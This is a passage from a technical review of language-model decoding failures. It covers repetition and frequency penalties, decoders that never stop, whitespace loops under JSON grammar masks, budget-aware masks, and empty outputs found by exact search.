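| 20 | 16.7 | Divided by 28 | 16.7 | Divided by 28 |
| 6 | 5 | Divided by 2.7 | 5 | Divided by 2.7 |
| −6 | −5 | Multiplied by 2.7 | −7.2 | Divided by 3.3 |

The correction fixes the direction of the penalty but not its uneven size. A token with a logit of 20 loses far more than one with a logit of 6, so among positive logits the penalty is largest for the most likely tokens. The size also depends on an arbitrary offset. If a used token has a logit of 10 and an unused one has 8, dividing by 1.2 lowers the used token to 8.3, which is still the higher of the two. Adding 10 to both logits doesn't change the model's probabilities, but the penalty now lowers the used token from 20 to 16.7, below the unused token's 18. The same θ can therefore have a much stronger effect in one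 model than in another.

The repetition penalty also ignores how often a token has appeared. Once the decoder has used two competing tokens, it penalizes both, and the one with the higher logit stays ahead. Greedy decoding can then leave a loop only if an unused token overtakes both, but in a long text, most suitable tokens have already been used.

### Penalties that grow with use

OpenAI's presence and frequency penalties subtract from the logit instead of dividing it, so their effect doesn't depend on the logit's sign or on a constant added to every logit. A presence penalty of 0.5 divides a used token's odds by 1.6, however often the token has appeared. The frequency penalty divides the odds by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of uses.

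| Earlier uses | Subtracted at a frequency penalty of 0.5 | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 10 | 5 | 148 |
| 20 | 10 | 22,026 |

About one word in twenty of ordinary English is "the", so a text reaches 20 uses after roughly 400 words. If the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.9, the penalty cuts it to about 1 in 2,450, assuming the alternatives are new to the text. In practice, "a", "of" and "this" have also accumulated penalties, so the penalty favors words that the text hasn't used yet, which after a few hundred words are mostly unusual ones.

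Repetition penalties can make a model misspell names it has used often. Suppose the model writes "Elena" as "El" and "ena", and after "El" it gives "ena" a probability of 0.999. After 12 uses, a frequency penalty of 0.5 divides the odds of "ena" by 403, so a sampler has about a 29% chance of picking something else if the other endings are unused. A human writer might avoid the repetition by switching to "she", but the decoder penalizes "ena" even after it has written "El", when only one ending makes sense.

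Programs are even more fragile, because changing a variable's name in one place stops the program from working, while replacing "the" with a synonym may only read oddly. Brackets, line breaks and indentation recur even more often than names. In prose, a penalty on the period favors run-on sentences. Ginart and colleagues observe that a strong repetition penalty can leave a decoder unable to use spaces or periods.

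### Penalties that reach the end token

A penalty on generated tokens lowers the logits of words already generated. It doesn't lower the logit of the end token, which normally appears only once, at the end, so an early ending becomes more likely.

Zhu and colleagues found that a large repetition penalty led GPT2-XL's decoder to pick the end token early and produce short texts. They added two corrections. The first limits the penalty to a window of recent tokens (the last 100, in one of their tests). The second lowers the end token's logit according to how far the text is from a target length.

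| Decoder | Average length | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 94.3 | 27.0 |
| Greedy with repetition penalty | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| Greedy with penalty, window and length correction | 94.5 | 95.4 |

MAUVE is an automatic score of how closely a set of texts resembles human writing. The repetition penalty raised this score substantially, despite its side effects, and the two corrections raised it further. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MAUVE is sensitive to length, so some of the gain from the corrections may come only from the texts being longer. Human judges preferred the full method to each of five other decoders in at least 64% of comparisons, but they saw only 50 samples and did not compare the full method with the repetition penalty alone.

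The length correction also depends on the sign of the end token's logit. It multiplies that logit by a constant and by the number of tokens remaining before the target length. This makes a negative logit far more negative, as intended, but would make a positive one so large that the text would end immediately.

A repetition penalty can also make a reply more likely to run past its natural end. Some implementations, including Hugging Face's, count tokens in the prompt as well as the output. In many chat formats, the token that ends a reply also closes each earlier turn, so these implementations penalize it from the start of every new reply. Developers have sometimes handled such tokens separately. Before a code change titled *sampling : refactor + optimize penalties sampler*, the penalty function in llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, took the end token and the newline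 token as separate inputs and had a setting for whether to penalize newlines.

### Penalties on long reasoning

Common tokens accumulate the largest penalties in long outputs, and reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. Ginart and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty on two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B, using GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. They allowed up to 24,000 tokens per answer, varied the temperature from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores over five runs. To detect loops, they combined a search for strings that occur at least 20 times with the judgment of another language model.

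Strong penalties made answers much worse. QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME fell from a little over 70% without a penalty to zero with a frequency penalty of 1.0. A repetition penalty of 1.5 produced loops in up to 90% of its AIME answers. Even a frequency penalty of 0.1, the lowest value OpenAI suggests for mild repetition, gave very poor results. Weaker repetition penalties modestly reduced looping at low temperatures, but up to about 4% of answers still contained loops, depending on the model and the task.

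A penalty on repetition can cause loops. If a comma has appeared 300 times, a frequency penalty of 0.1 subtracts 30 from its logit and divides its odds by about ten trillion. Once the penalty has removed the common tokens, the decoder has to choose among tokens that make little sense in context. Suppose the best of these has a logit 3 higher than the next. At a frequency penalty of 0.3, greedy decoding writes it about ten times before its logit falls below the next one's, and then repeats that one instead. Self-reinforcement can make each run longer. Ginart and colleagues show an output from QwQ-32B with this cycling pattern, at a frequency penalty of 0.3 and a temperature of zero.

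### The Lempel-Ziv penalty

Ginart and colleagues propose a penalty that depends on repeated sequences instead of single tokens. They base it on Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind common file formats such as gzip, which saves space by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. The pointer records how long the match is and how far back it lies. A token that continues a long match adds almost nothing to the compressed text, and can even shorten it, while an unseen token adds many bits. At each step, the decoder computes how many bits every possible next token would add, and changes the logits accordingly:

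new logit = old logit + α × (change in compressed length, in bits)

They set α to 0.15, looked for matches in a window of 512 tokens, and compared them with the most recent 32. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the formula gives adjustments such as these:

| Possible next token | Change in bits | Added to its logit |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the window | +17 | +2.55 |
| Last seen 100 tokens back, without extending a match | +6.6 | +1.0 |
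| Completes an immediate repeat of 32 tokens | −5 | −0.75 |

The gap between the first and last rows is 3.3, so the penalty can't change the odds between two tokens by more than a factor of about 27, however long the text is. It also stops applying to tokens once they leave the window. Both limits keep the comma usable. A factor of 27 is too small to break an established loop in which the next repeat is nearly certain, so the penalty probably works by acting early, before self-reinforcement builds up.

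In their tests, it virtually eliminated loops without lowering accuracy, even with greedy decoding, and it slowed a 32-billion-parameter model by only 0.03%. But the margin for error looks narrow, since they report that an α of 0.1 was sometimes too weak and 0.2 sometimes too strong. They also expect worse results when a user asks for repetition, such as the letter "a" 100 times. Their two benchmarks don't cover programming, where long repeated passages are often correct.

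### Training against repetition

Xu and colleagues addressed loops during training instead. They fed their model sentences repeated many times and trained it to give each copy a lower probability than the one before. This reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Because the training examples repeat whole sentences, the model can still learn that names and common phrases may recur.

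*Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (Fan, Ma and Li, 2026) reports that a model trained with a penalty on repeated tokens shifted to rare words, which avoided the penalty but fragmented the text. The paper gives no figures for this. If a decoding penalty has this effect, a user can switch it off, but a shift learned in training stays in the model's parameters.

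## Constraints that stop a text from ending, from 2020

A decoder keeps generating text until it picks the end token, which it can't do if it has removed that token from its candidates. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) that greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling and top-p sampling can all run forever on a model that always stops under unadjusted sampling.

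A language model is called consistent if it gives infinitely long texts a total probability of zero. Common architectures keep every logit within a fixed range, so the probability of the end token never falls below some small positive number ξ. The chance that a sampled text is still going after t tokens is then at most (1 − ξ)^t, which shrinks toward zero as t grows. If ξ is 0.001, fewer than one text in 20,000 lasts beyond 10,000 tokens.

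A decoder is incomplete if it considers only part of the vocabulary at each step, as greedy decoding and top-k sampling do. The number ξ sets a minimum probability for the end token, but doesn't limit how low the token can rank. Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.001 at every step and ten other tokens are always more probable. Sampling from the full vocabulary stops after about 1,000 tokens on average, but top-k sampling with k = 10 never stops. For their proof, Welleck and colleagues constructed a small network in which the end token always ranks last, so a decoder that excludes even just the lowest-ranked token at each step can't end the text.

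The proof shows that endless output is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. To measure this, the researchers trained two kinds of recurrent network on sentences from Wikipedia, a simple one (tanh-RNN) and one that retains information better over long sequences (LSTM). They gave each network the first ten tokens of a sentence and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text.

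| Decoder | tanh-RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted sampling | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Greedy | 12.35% | 1.53% |
| Beam of 2 | 1.38% | 0.07% |
| Beam of 4 | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| Top-k of 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Top-p of 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.13% |

The rates fall quickly as the decoder keeps more candidates. The sampling rows in the table use far tighter settings than most people would choose, so for ordinary text, failure to end is mainly a problem of greedy decoding. It wasn't limited to small recurrent networks. With the smallest GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, greedy decoding reached a limit of 500 tokens on 37.91% of prompts. The table uses a higher limit, so that figure is hard to compare with it, but the human-written continuations were rarely close to 500 tokens long.

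To fix this for sampling, Welleck and colleagues propose always keeping the end token among the candidates. Rescaling can then only raise its probability, so the (1 − ξ)^t bound still holds. This doesn't help greedy decoding, which keeps only one candidate.

### Models that have to stop

Their other repair changes the model. In a self-terminating model, the probability of the end token at step t is

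P(end at t) = 1 − s₁ × s₂ × … × s_t

The model computes each s from the text so far, and none can exceed 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant. Each step multiplies the product by another number below one, so the probability of ending keeps rising. At token t it is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^t, and once it passes one half, even greedy decoding has to pick the end token. With ε at 0.001, that happens by token 693. With ε at 0.0001, it can take almost 7,000 tokens, which is why 0.18% of the LSTM's greedy outputs still reached the 1,500-token limit.

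The repair made the models worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity, where lower is better. The LSTM's perplexity rose from 178 to 186 with ε at 0.001 and to 220 with ε at 0.01. For GPT-2, self-termination cut the share of endless outputs from 37.91% to zero but raised perplexity from 20.9 to 27.3.

Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, explain the loss with two sentences: "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." The text could easily end after "boy", but once a comma follows, the probability of ending should drop to almost nothing. A self-terminating model can't lower it again. Their version only sets a floor, f:

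P(end at t) = f_t + (1 − f_t) × σ_t, where f_t = 1 − (1 − ε)^t

Here σ_t is a number between zero and one that the model computes at each step. The probability of ending can now rise at a period and fall after a comma, as long as it stays above the floor.

With ε at 0.00001, this model's perplexity was 20.69, about the same as ordinary GPT-2's 20.72. But with such a small ε, the floor is only 1% after 1,000 tokens and doesn't reach one half until about token 69,000, far beyond GPT-2's limit of 1,024. Greedy decoding still reached 1,000 tokens on 23% of prompts, against 27% for the ordinary model, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. Raising ε fifty-fold cut the rate to 7% but increased perplexity to 21.63. A guarantee that a text will eventually end therefore helps little under a fixed length limit, unless the floor rises fast enough to disturb ordinary text.

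### Whitespace loops in structured output

A grammar mask for JSON blocks the end token until the object's last bracket closes, because the object is incomplete before then. But JSON allows any amount of whitespace around brackets, colons and commas, so a model can keep adding valid whitespace there without getting closer to the end of the text.

Suppose a developer turns on a JSON mask, but the prompt is only "Who won the 2020 World Series?" The model's most probable first token is "The", which the mask forbids. Suppose the only allowed tokens are a newline, with a probability of 0.001, and an opening brace, with a probability of 0.00001. Rescaling raises the newline to 99% and the brace to 1%. After the newline, "The" is still the model's most probable token, and the mask forbids it again, so the most likely output is another newline.

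If the probability of another blank is a constant q, the decoder writes q / (1 − q) blanks on average before it moves on. That is 99 blanks when q is 0.99 and about 1,000 when q is 0.999. At 0.999, about one run in 60 is still writing blanks after 4,096 tokens.

In practice q is unlikely to stay constant, because repetition reinforces itself. With a constant one in ten chance of leaving, the loop would end after nine blanks on average. If the chance instead starts at one in ten and halves with every blank, the chances add up to only 0.2, and about 81% of runs never leave. A real model's chance of leaving never reaches zero, for the same reason that the end token's probability doesn't, but it can become too small to matter within any token limit.

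Truncation can remove even that small chance of producing the bracket. Under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, a blank whose probability exceeds 0.9 is the only candidate left. Greedy decoding produces blanks indefinitely if they are the most probable allowed tokens at every step. In both cases the text continues because the decoder excludes the bracket and the mask has already excluded the end token.

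Loops can also start in the middle of an object. In April 2024, a developer of Outlines, an open-source library for constrained decoding, wrote that repeated newlines were a common problem in its JSON output. *Provide more restrictive defaults for white space patterns in JSON* (rlouf, 2024), which recorded the fix in May, describes a model that has to write 12 spaces of indentation. The model often gives a 13th space a high probability, then a 14th, and never leaves the loop. Outlines therefore changed its default to allow at most one space between elements and no newlines or indentation. After that one space, the decoder has to write the next part of the object.

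The new default stops only loops between elements. A JSON string can contain any number of newlines, written as the escape code \n, and a mask that accepts free text allows every one of them. In *Random Endless \n Output in Gemini API 1.5 Pro Responses*, a developer shows such a case with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Partway through a string about a company's shareholders, the output turned into newlines and continued to the 8,192-token limit. The developer had set top-p to 0.9, so a newline with a probability above 0.9 would have been the only token available to sample.

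### Reports from vendors and developers

OpenAI's guide to structured outputs, which now uses GPT-5.6 in its examples, warns that without an explicit instruction to write JSON, a model in JSON mode may produce "an unending stream of whitespace" up to the token limit. To prevent this, the API rejects JSON-mode requests unless the string "JSON" appears in the context. Microsoft's *JSON mode* repeats the warning. However, a prompt can contain the string without instructing the model to write JSON. According to a reply in the forum thread *Structured Outputs Infinite \n Newline Characters*, the instruction "never produce JSON" is enough to cause a loop.

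JSON mode enforces only valid syntax, and OpenAI recommends supplying a full schema instead. But loops also occur with schemas. In *Structured output returned 138 k blank/newline characters in JSON response*, a developer using GPT-5.1 received some valid data followed by about 138,000 blank characters. A reply attributes this to the prompt, which asked for a list at the top level and a written report after the JSON. The schema allowed neither, so the prompt raised the probability of text that the mask then blocked.

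*OpenAI gpt-5-mini with_structured_output returns malformed JSON filled with whitespace* describes an intermittent failure with a schema that had two fields, "flow" and "response". One output began {"flow":"hmc" and then ran to more than 43,000 lines of spaces, tabs and newlines. The developer saw the same problem with GPT-5.4 mini and nano. A badly written prompt may have caused it. The schema's description of "response" said that the field was only for off-topic messages, so the natural next token after "hmc" was a closing brace. But OpenAI's strict schemas make every field required, so if the request used one, the mask would have forbidden the brace and allowed only a comma or more whitespace.

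*JSON Schema causes issues with Gemini Pro/Flash* is one of the few such reports that compare the same request with and without the constraint. With a four-field schema and a temperature of zero, Gemini repeated tokens until it reached the limit. The person who passed the report to Google's engineers got a proper response from the same setup after turning JSON mode off. Another user later solved the problem by switching to Google's newer software library, which suggests the way the old library sent the request also contributed. Developers have since described similar loops in Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example in *Gemini-2.5-flash repeats tokens until max-tokens reached in structured output*.

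Forum reports show that these loops occur, but not how often, because people post when something breaks and nobody counts the requests that worked. Vendors' pages don't give rates either, although Together AI's *Troubleshooting structured output generation*, from September 2025, lists repeated newlines as a common symptom of failed output.

Users in *Structured output with responses API returns tons of \n\n\n\n* suggest repetition penalties and a lower output limit as workarounds. A lower limit reduces the cost of a loop but still leaves the JSON incomplete, and it may cut off good long answers. It is probably better to give the model a valid way to output what the constraint would otherwise block. OpenAI's API returns refusals in a separate field that doesn't have to match the schema, and its guide recommends telling the model to return empty values when the input doesn't fit the task.

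### Programs that never finish

A grammar can also allow things other than whitespace without limit. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) presents a decoder for short programs that define spells and abilities in a video game. Its mask enforces syntax and types, and permits only variables and functions that exist. Li and colleagues proved that every finished program will run without errors and halt, but they couldn't prove that the decoder will finish writing a program.

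They ran the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder ten times on each of eight prompts and counted a run as failed if it passed 1,500 tokens. The constrained decoder failed only by passing this limit, usually while repeating itself. Without the mask, the typical failures were invented variables and wrong syntax. The constrained decoder still had the highest success rate.

In one failure, a mask led a model, one character at a time, into an arithmetic expression that never ended. The language required semicolons and didn't allow comments. The model left out a semicolon and began the next line with a slash, apparently the first half of the "//" that opens a comment in many languages. Because the statement was still open, the parser accepted the slash as a division sign, and the model had to continue the calculation. Later lines began with a hyphen, the first half of a comment marker in Lua, and the parser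 treated each one as a minus sign, which continued the expression. Li and colleagues note that forbidding line breaks inside expressions would have prevented this.

In another failed run, the model wrote several functions that only called other functions, and then kept adding more of them. The mask is less clearly the cause here, because this looks like the ordinary self-reinforcement of repeated text, which could have happened without a constraint.

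### Masks that count the remaining tokens

The masks described so far allow a token if some valid text could follow it, however long. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, by Meihua Dang and colleagues, gives the example of a decoder that keeps opening braces. Each brace is valid because enough closing braces could still follow, but the decoder may reach the token limit before it closes them. In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) list Outlines, XGrammar and several other grammar systems that ignore how many tokens remain. They also point out that raising the limit doesn't necessarily help, because these masks don't measure how far the text is from completion.

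Dang and colleagues allow a token only if a valid text can still be finished within the budget. They represent the constraint as a finite automaton and work backward from the token limit:

1. With no tokens left, only the automaton's accepting states, where the text is complete, are safe.
2. With one token left, a state is safe if some token leads from it to an accepting state.
3. With two tokens left, a state is safe if some token leads to a state that is safe with one left, and so on back to the start.

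At each step, the decoder masks every token that doesn't lead to a state safe for the number of tokens remaining. If any valid text fits within the token limit, the output is certain to satisfy the constraint.

They tested this on 1,000 requests in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to write a function call in JSON. The ordinary mask produced a valid call for 95.26% of the requests, and the budget-aware mask did so for all of them. Compared with unconstrained decoding, the ordinary mask slowed generation by 8% and the budget-aware mask by 10%, so tracking the budget added little delay.

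A finite automaton can't represent unlimited nesting, so the constraint has to cap how deeply brackets can nest. Other methods avoid this by estimating the fewest tokens that would close everything still open. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) does this for JSON. Collura and colleagues extend the idea to all context-free grammars, the class that covers the syntax of most programming languages. They prove that their decoder returns a valid output whenever the shortest completion it has calculated fits within the token limit. Besides applying a mask, their decoder raises the scores of tokens that lead toward completion.

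None of these guarantees concerns the content of the output. Suppose a schema requires an object with one integer, such as {"x":0}, the limit is 512 tokens, and the shortest object takes five. If the grammar permits unlimited whitespace, a decoder in a loop can write 507 blanks before the mask forces it to produce the object, and the integer may be whichever digit is most probable at that point. An ordinary mask would leave the receiving program with incomplete JSON, and it would report an error, but with the budget-aware mask the program gets a valid object and may use the number. A developer using such a mask should still check for outputs that came close to the limit.

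A budget-aware mask also doesn't correct the distorted probabilities of valid texts. In Dang and colleagues' example of three equally likely strings that local masking samples unequally, the strings all have the same length, so they all fit the budget and counting tokens doesn't make the sampling more equal. The mask is binary, so it allows any token with a valid continuation, even one that the model would almost never write.

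Dang and colleagues therefore add a second method that estimates how likely a valid continuation is. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of sequences, to imitate the language model. They can combine it with the automaton to calculate, for each possible next token, the probability that the simpler model would go on to satisfy the constraint. The decoder then favors tokens for which this probability is higher.

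They tested all three methods with sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several texts in parallel, repeatedly drops those that have become improbable under the target distribution, and copies the others. The table shows the share of 500 questions from Spider, a standard SQL benchmark, that the resulting database queries answered correctly.

| Method | One text | Four texts | Eight texts |
|---|---|---|---|
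| Ordinary mask | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Budget-aware mask | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| With probability estimates | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With a single text, which is how most people use constrained decoding, neither new method beat the ordinary mask. With several texts, the gains are at most 2.5 points, and with only 500 questions, some of them could be due to chance. On the function calls, with four texts, the probability estimates raised the share of valid outputs by 4.7 points but the share of correct ones by only 1.2, from 69.3% to 70.5%. So most of the calls that the ordinary mask left unfinished were probably still wrong when completed. The estimates also made generation 3 to 10 times slower than with no constraint, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model.

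## What exact search finds once the empty output is excluded, 2020–2023

If a translation model's most probable output (its mode) is empty, the obvious remedy is to exclude the empty output and search again. Whether this helps depends on what the model ranks next. A few bad outputs may rank above many good ones, as in the 95-output example, or the next output may be bad in a different way. Researchers disagreed about which to expect because they disagreed about why bad modes arise. In 2023, Yoshida and colleagues ran exact searches to see which happens.

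### Model error or the wrong target

Stahlberg and Byrne regarded the empty translations as a serious error in the model. On this view, a better model would give its highest probability to a good translation, and a decoding rule only hides the error.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the decision to search for the mode at all. A model spreads its probability over a vast number of translations, so a bad mode is weak evidence that the rest are bad. They also rejected label bias as an explanation. In their view, it arises when a model must commit to part of its output before it has the whole input, but an ordinary translation model has the full source sentence at every step.

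To see what their models had learned, they drew 1,000 unadjusted samples for each source sentence. On news text in English and German, the samples together covered only 7% to 9% of the total probability, and they included the beam search output for fewer than half of the sentences. When an empty translation appeared, it made up about 1.2 of every 1,000 samples. In a separate test on held-out training data, the samples were about as long as human translations, while beam search outputs were usually shorter.

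Eikema and Aziz therefore proposed choosing a translation by how well it agrees with the others, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The decoder draws S samples, y₁ to y_S, and gives each candidate h the score

score(h) = (1/S) × Σ u(y_s, h)

Here u measures the similarity of two translations, and the sum runs over all the samples. An empty text resembles almost none of the others, so it scores badly even without a ban. With 30 samples, the method beat beam search on Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 METEOR points to 24.3) but lost on German (34.4 to 37.1). METEOR was also the similarity measure, which probably inflates the method's scores.

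The most probable text can also be unlike nearly all the others. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a random sequence in which each digit is a one with probability 0.8 and otherwise a zero. The most probable sequence is all ones, but a long sequence almost always has about 80% ones. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, lists this among the explanations for why the most probable text can be bad. Another explanation it lists is that this text has so little probability that small estimation errors determine which text ranks first. But random errors alone don't explain why the same text, the empty one, is the most probable for about half of all sentences.

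### Beam search and evenly spread information

In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) asked why beam search works well even though it often fails to find the most probable output. Their answer uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, which is zero for a token with probability 1 and large for an improbable one. Some linguists hypothesize that people prefer sentences that spread surprisal evenly. For example, the optional "that" in "the family that you cook for" signals a new clause before its content begins, so no single word has to convey both.

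They proved that greedy decoding returns the text with the highest value of

log P(y | x) − λ × Σ (u_t − m_t)²

as λ grows without limit. Here u_t is the surprisal of the token at step t, and m_t is the lowest surprisal available at that step. A similar formula describes beam search. A narrow beam therefore acts like a penalty on any token much less probable than its best alternatives. An empty translation consists of one such token, so the penalty hits it hard.

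A simpler version penalizes the sum of the squared surprisals. In the earlier 20-token example, the correct translation scored −10.2 and the empty one −9.9. Each token in the correct translation has a surprisal of 0.51, so the squares add up to about 5, compared with 98 for the empty translation. With λ at only 0.01, the scores become −10.3 and −10.9, so the correct translation now scores higher.

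The penalties also worked on real sentences. On 1,000 English–French examples, widening the beam from 5 to 500 cut the BLEU score from 36.4 to 14.7 without a penalty. With a penalty, the score stayed near 36. However, the penalties that measure evenness most directly, such as the variance of the surprisals, did worst of those tested. Meister and colleagues suggest that the others did better because they also penalize high surprisal itself. The results support avoiding very improbable tokens more clearly than keeping surprisal even. They also explain how beam search avoids a bad mode, but they don't explain why the model has one.

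### A little noise in the training data

Yoshida and colleagues point to noise in the training data, which can give even a perfect model a bad mode. Suppose a request has N equally likely good outputs, and a fraction ε of the training examples are replaced at random by one of M bad outputs. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/M. A bad output becomes the mode when

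ε/M > (1 − ε)/N, which means ε > 1 / (1 + N/M)

This gives the threshold of one third in the earlier example, which had 20 good outputs and 10 bad ones. Now suppose the task is to write a scientific abstract, and 100 independent two-way choices of wording give 2¹⁰⁰ good outputs. If there are still 10 bad ones, the threshold falls to about 8 in 10³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, the mode would be a bad output by a wide margin, but a sampler would produce a bad output only about once in a trillion runs.

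Real training data contain far more noise than that. Yoshida's thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), examines Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings that developers often use to train translation systems. In its German–English part, about 0.39% of the 1.9 million pairs, or one in 256, match a German text with an empty English one, which makes the empty text the most common English "sentence" in the data. A sentence that leaves the translator more than eight independent two-way choices has more than 256 good translations, so the empty output can be more probable than any one of them.

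Copies of the source have a similar effect. If 1% of the training translations repeat the source, the copy becomes the most probable output once a sentence has more than about 100 equally probable translations. Yoshida cites a 2018 experiment by Ott and colleagues in which adding 1% copies to the training data lowered the BLEU score by 3.3 points with a beam size of 20.

Noisy training data and model error can both contribute to the same bad mode. Yoshida accepts that if a developer deleted every empty translation before training, any probability the model gave to the empty output would be an error, but considers it an understandable generalization. Europarl also contains truncated translations, such as a German sentence meaning "And the lyrics continue:" paired with the single word "And". A model trained on these learns that a translation may end far too early, and may generalize this to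 ending before the first word. In 2020, Shi and colleagues made that generalization harder by using a different end token for each position in the sentence, and beam search then returned empty outputs much less often.

### Tasks with few good answers

If the noise account is right, bad modes should be rare in tasks with few good answers. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) used the same architecture to compare translation with grammatical error correction, which usually leaves much less choice of wording. Translation quality peaked at a beam of 4 and then dropped sharply, while correction quality levelled off at a beam of about 10. The correction model gave its most probable output 40% of the total probability on average, so a bad output that got a small amount of probability from noise could not outrank it.

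The two tasks differ in other ways too, so Riley and Chiang (2022) varied a single task in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*. They trained translation models on source sentences cut to a fixed percentage of their length, with the full translation as the target. The less of the source a model receives, the more translations are acceptable. As they cut more of the source, beam search outputs became more repetitive, and those from wider beams became much too short. Random samples from the same models had neither problem.

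However, Riley and Chiang doubt that a wider spread of probability is itself the cause. They also trained models with label smoothing, which moves some probability from the correct token to the rest of the vocabulary. Label smoothing spread the probability over more texts but hardly affected the length or repetitiveness of beam search outputs. They suggest instead that the models make too little use of context. With greedy decoding, a model that predicted each token only from its overall frequency would repeat "the" forever. Its most probable output would be empty, because every text includes the end token and each additional token lowers the probability.

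This is weak evidence against the noise account, because that account depends on how many good outputs share the probability, and label smoothing mostly adds probability to nonsense. Their widest beam was also only 20. In Murray and Chiang's example, the empty translation ranked 622nd at the first step, so a beam that size would rarely have found it.

### The exact modes of five models

Yoshida and colleagues modified the 2019 search algorithm to use less memory and ran it on five models. Three of these have 7 billion parameters: LLaMA-7B, a general model that Meta released in 2023, and Alpaca and Guanaco, which are versions of LLaMA-7B trained further to follow instructions. All three received the same 1,000 instructions.

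| Model | Task | Share of inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, trained on short stories | Writing a story's last sentence | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Answering instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Answering instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | Answering instructions | 7.7% |

The empty answer was the mode far more often than its probability might suggest. On average, LLaMA-7B assigned it a probability of about 1 in 9,000, Alpaca 1 in 56,000 and Guanaco 1 in 400,000. Sampling from Guanaco would almost never produce an empty reply, but exact search returned one for about one prompt in 13.

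Open-ended requests were the most likely to have an empty mode. Guanaco's mode was empty for a request to plan a road trip across northern Italy, but not for the question "What is the oldest country in the world?" As in the 2019 tests, longer sources had empty modes more often, even though the translation model gave the empty output a lower probability for them. The number of good translations grows roughly exponentially with length, and the probability of the empty output fell much more slowly than that.

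These patterns fit the noise account, but they don't rule out model error. The story data were much cleaner than typical translation data, yet GPT-2 still gave the empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000. Although Yoshida and colleagues' argument shows that a bad mode doesn't prove model error, they call this case a definite model error. They suspect that the training on stories didn't fully override what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where texts end.

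The three larger models also had bad modes that weren't empty, which a ban on empty output would not remove. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was the string `<nooutput>`, apparently a placeholder for a missing answer. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA-7B's often repeated the prompt. When the prompt was a message telling children to keep the cats away from a new puppy, LLaMA-7B's most probable reply was the same message, word for word.

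### Under the empty translation

For the translation and story models, empty output seemed to be the only common fault, so Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of an exact length, such as 12 tokens. Their general method, which they call attribute-conditional search, looks for the most probable text with a chosen attribute. With exact search, this gives the same result as banning every text without the attribute.

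One of their examples is a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The human translation, "Thailand Bomb Blasts At Tourist Hotspots Kill Four", is 14 tokens long. The lengths in the table include the end token, and the probabilities come from the reported log-probabilities.

| Length in tokens | Most probable translation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | 1 in 2,700 |
| 4 | Four people died | 1 in 10,100 |
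| 6 | Four people were killed. | 1 in 17,500 |
| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | 1 in 31,900 |
| 10 | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | 1 in 41,400 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 1 in 14,800 |

All the nonempty translations are readable, and the longer ones include more of the headline. The 12-token translation is more probable than those with 6, 8 or 10 tokens.

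The table illustrates why outputs could still be short under the minimum length that Stahlberg and Byrne set. With a minimum of four tokens, "Four people died" scores higher than every longer translation in the table, though it mentions neither the bomb nor Thailand. With a minimum of five, the 12-token translation scores highest among those in the table that are long enough. When the output must have an exact length, leaving words out brings no advantage, and a sentence that breaks off halfway still needs an improbable end token, so a complete sentence usually scores highest if one fits that length.

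The two studies also measured different things. Stahlberg and Byrne reported the lengths of their outputs but printed no examples. Length alone doesn't show whether a translation is fluent, because a fluent translation can still be far too short.

Yoshida and colleagues say the exact-length modes are almost always high-quality if the length is sufficient. Their random examples show how much the quality depends on length. For ten short sources, all the 12-token modes were complete sentences, although one had a stray "#" at each end and another turned "Leave your parents to me" into "Leave it to me to be assured of my parents". For ten longer sources, whose human translations had roughly 25 to 35 tokens, two of the 12-token modes broke off, including "Tata steel sources warned that it could still sell the". At 10 tokens, at least six were fragments or unrelated to the source, such as "Chargé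 d'affaires a.i." for the sentence about Tata Steel.

The story model did better. The researchers judged all 30 of its randomly chosen exact-length endings to be grammatical and relevant. But the required length could change what happened in a story. In one, Kaylee's parents take her to a farm with many beagle puppies and let her choose one. The model's most probable ending of any length was "Kaylee picked a beagle puppy." The most probable five-token ending was "Kaylee cried.", and in the most probable eight-token ending she picked a black lab.

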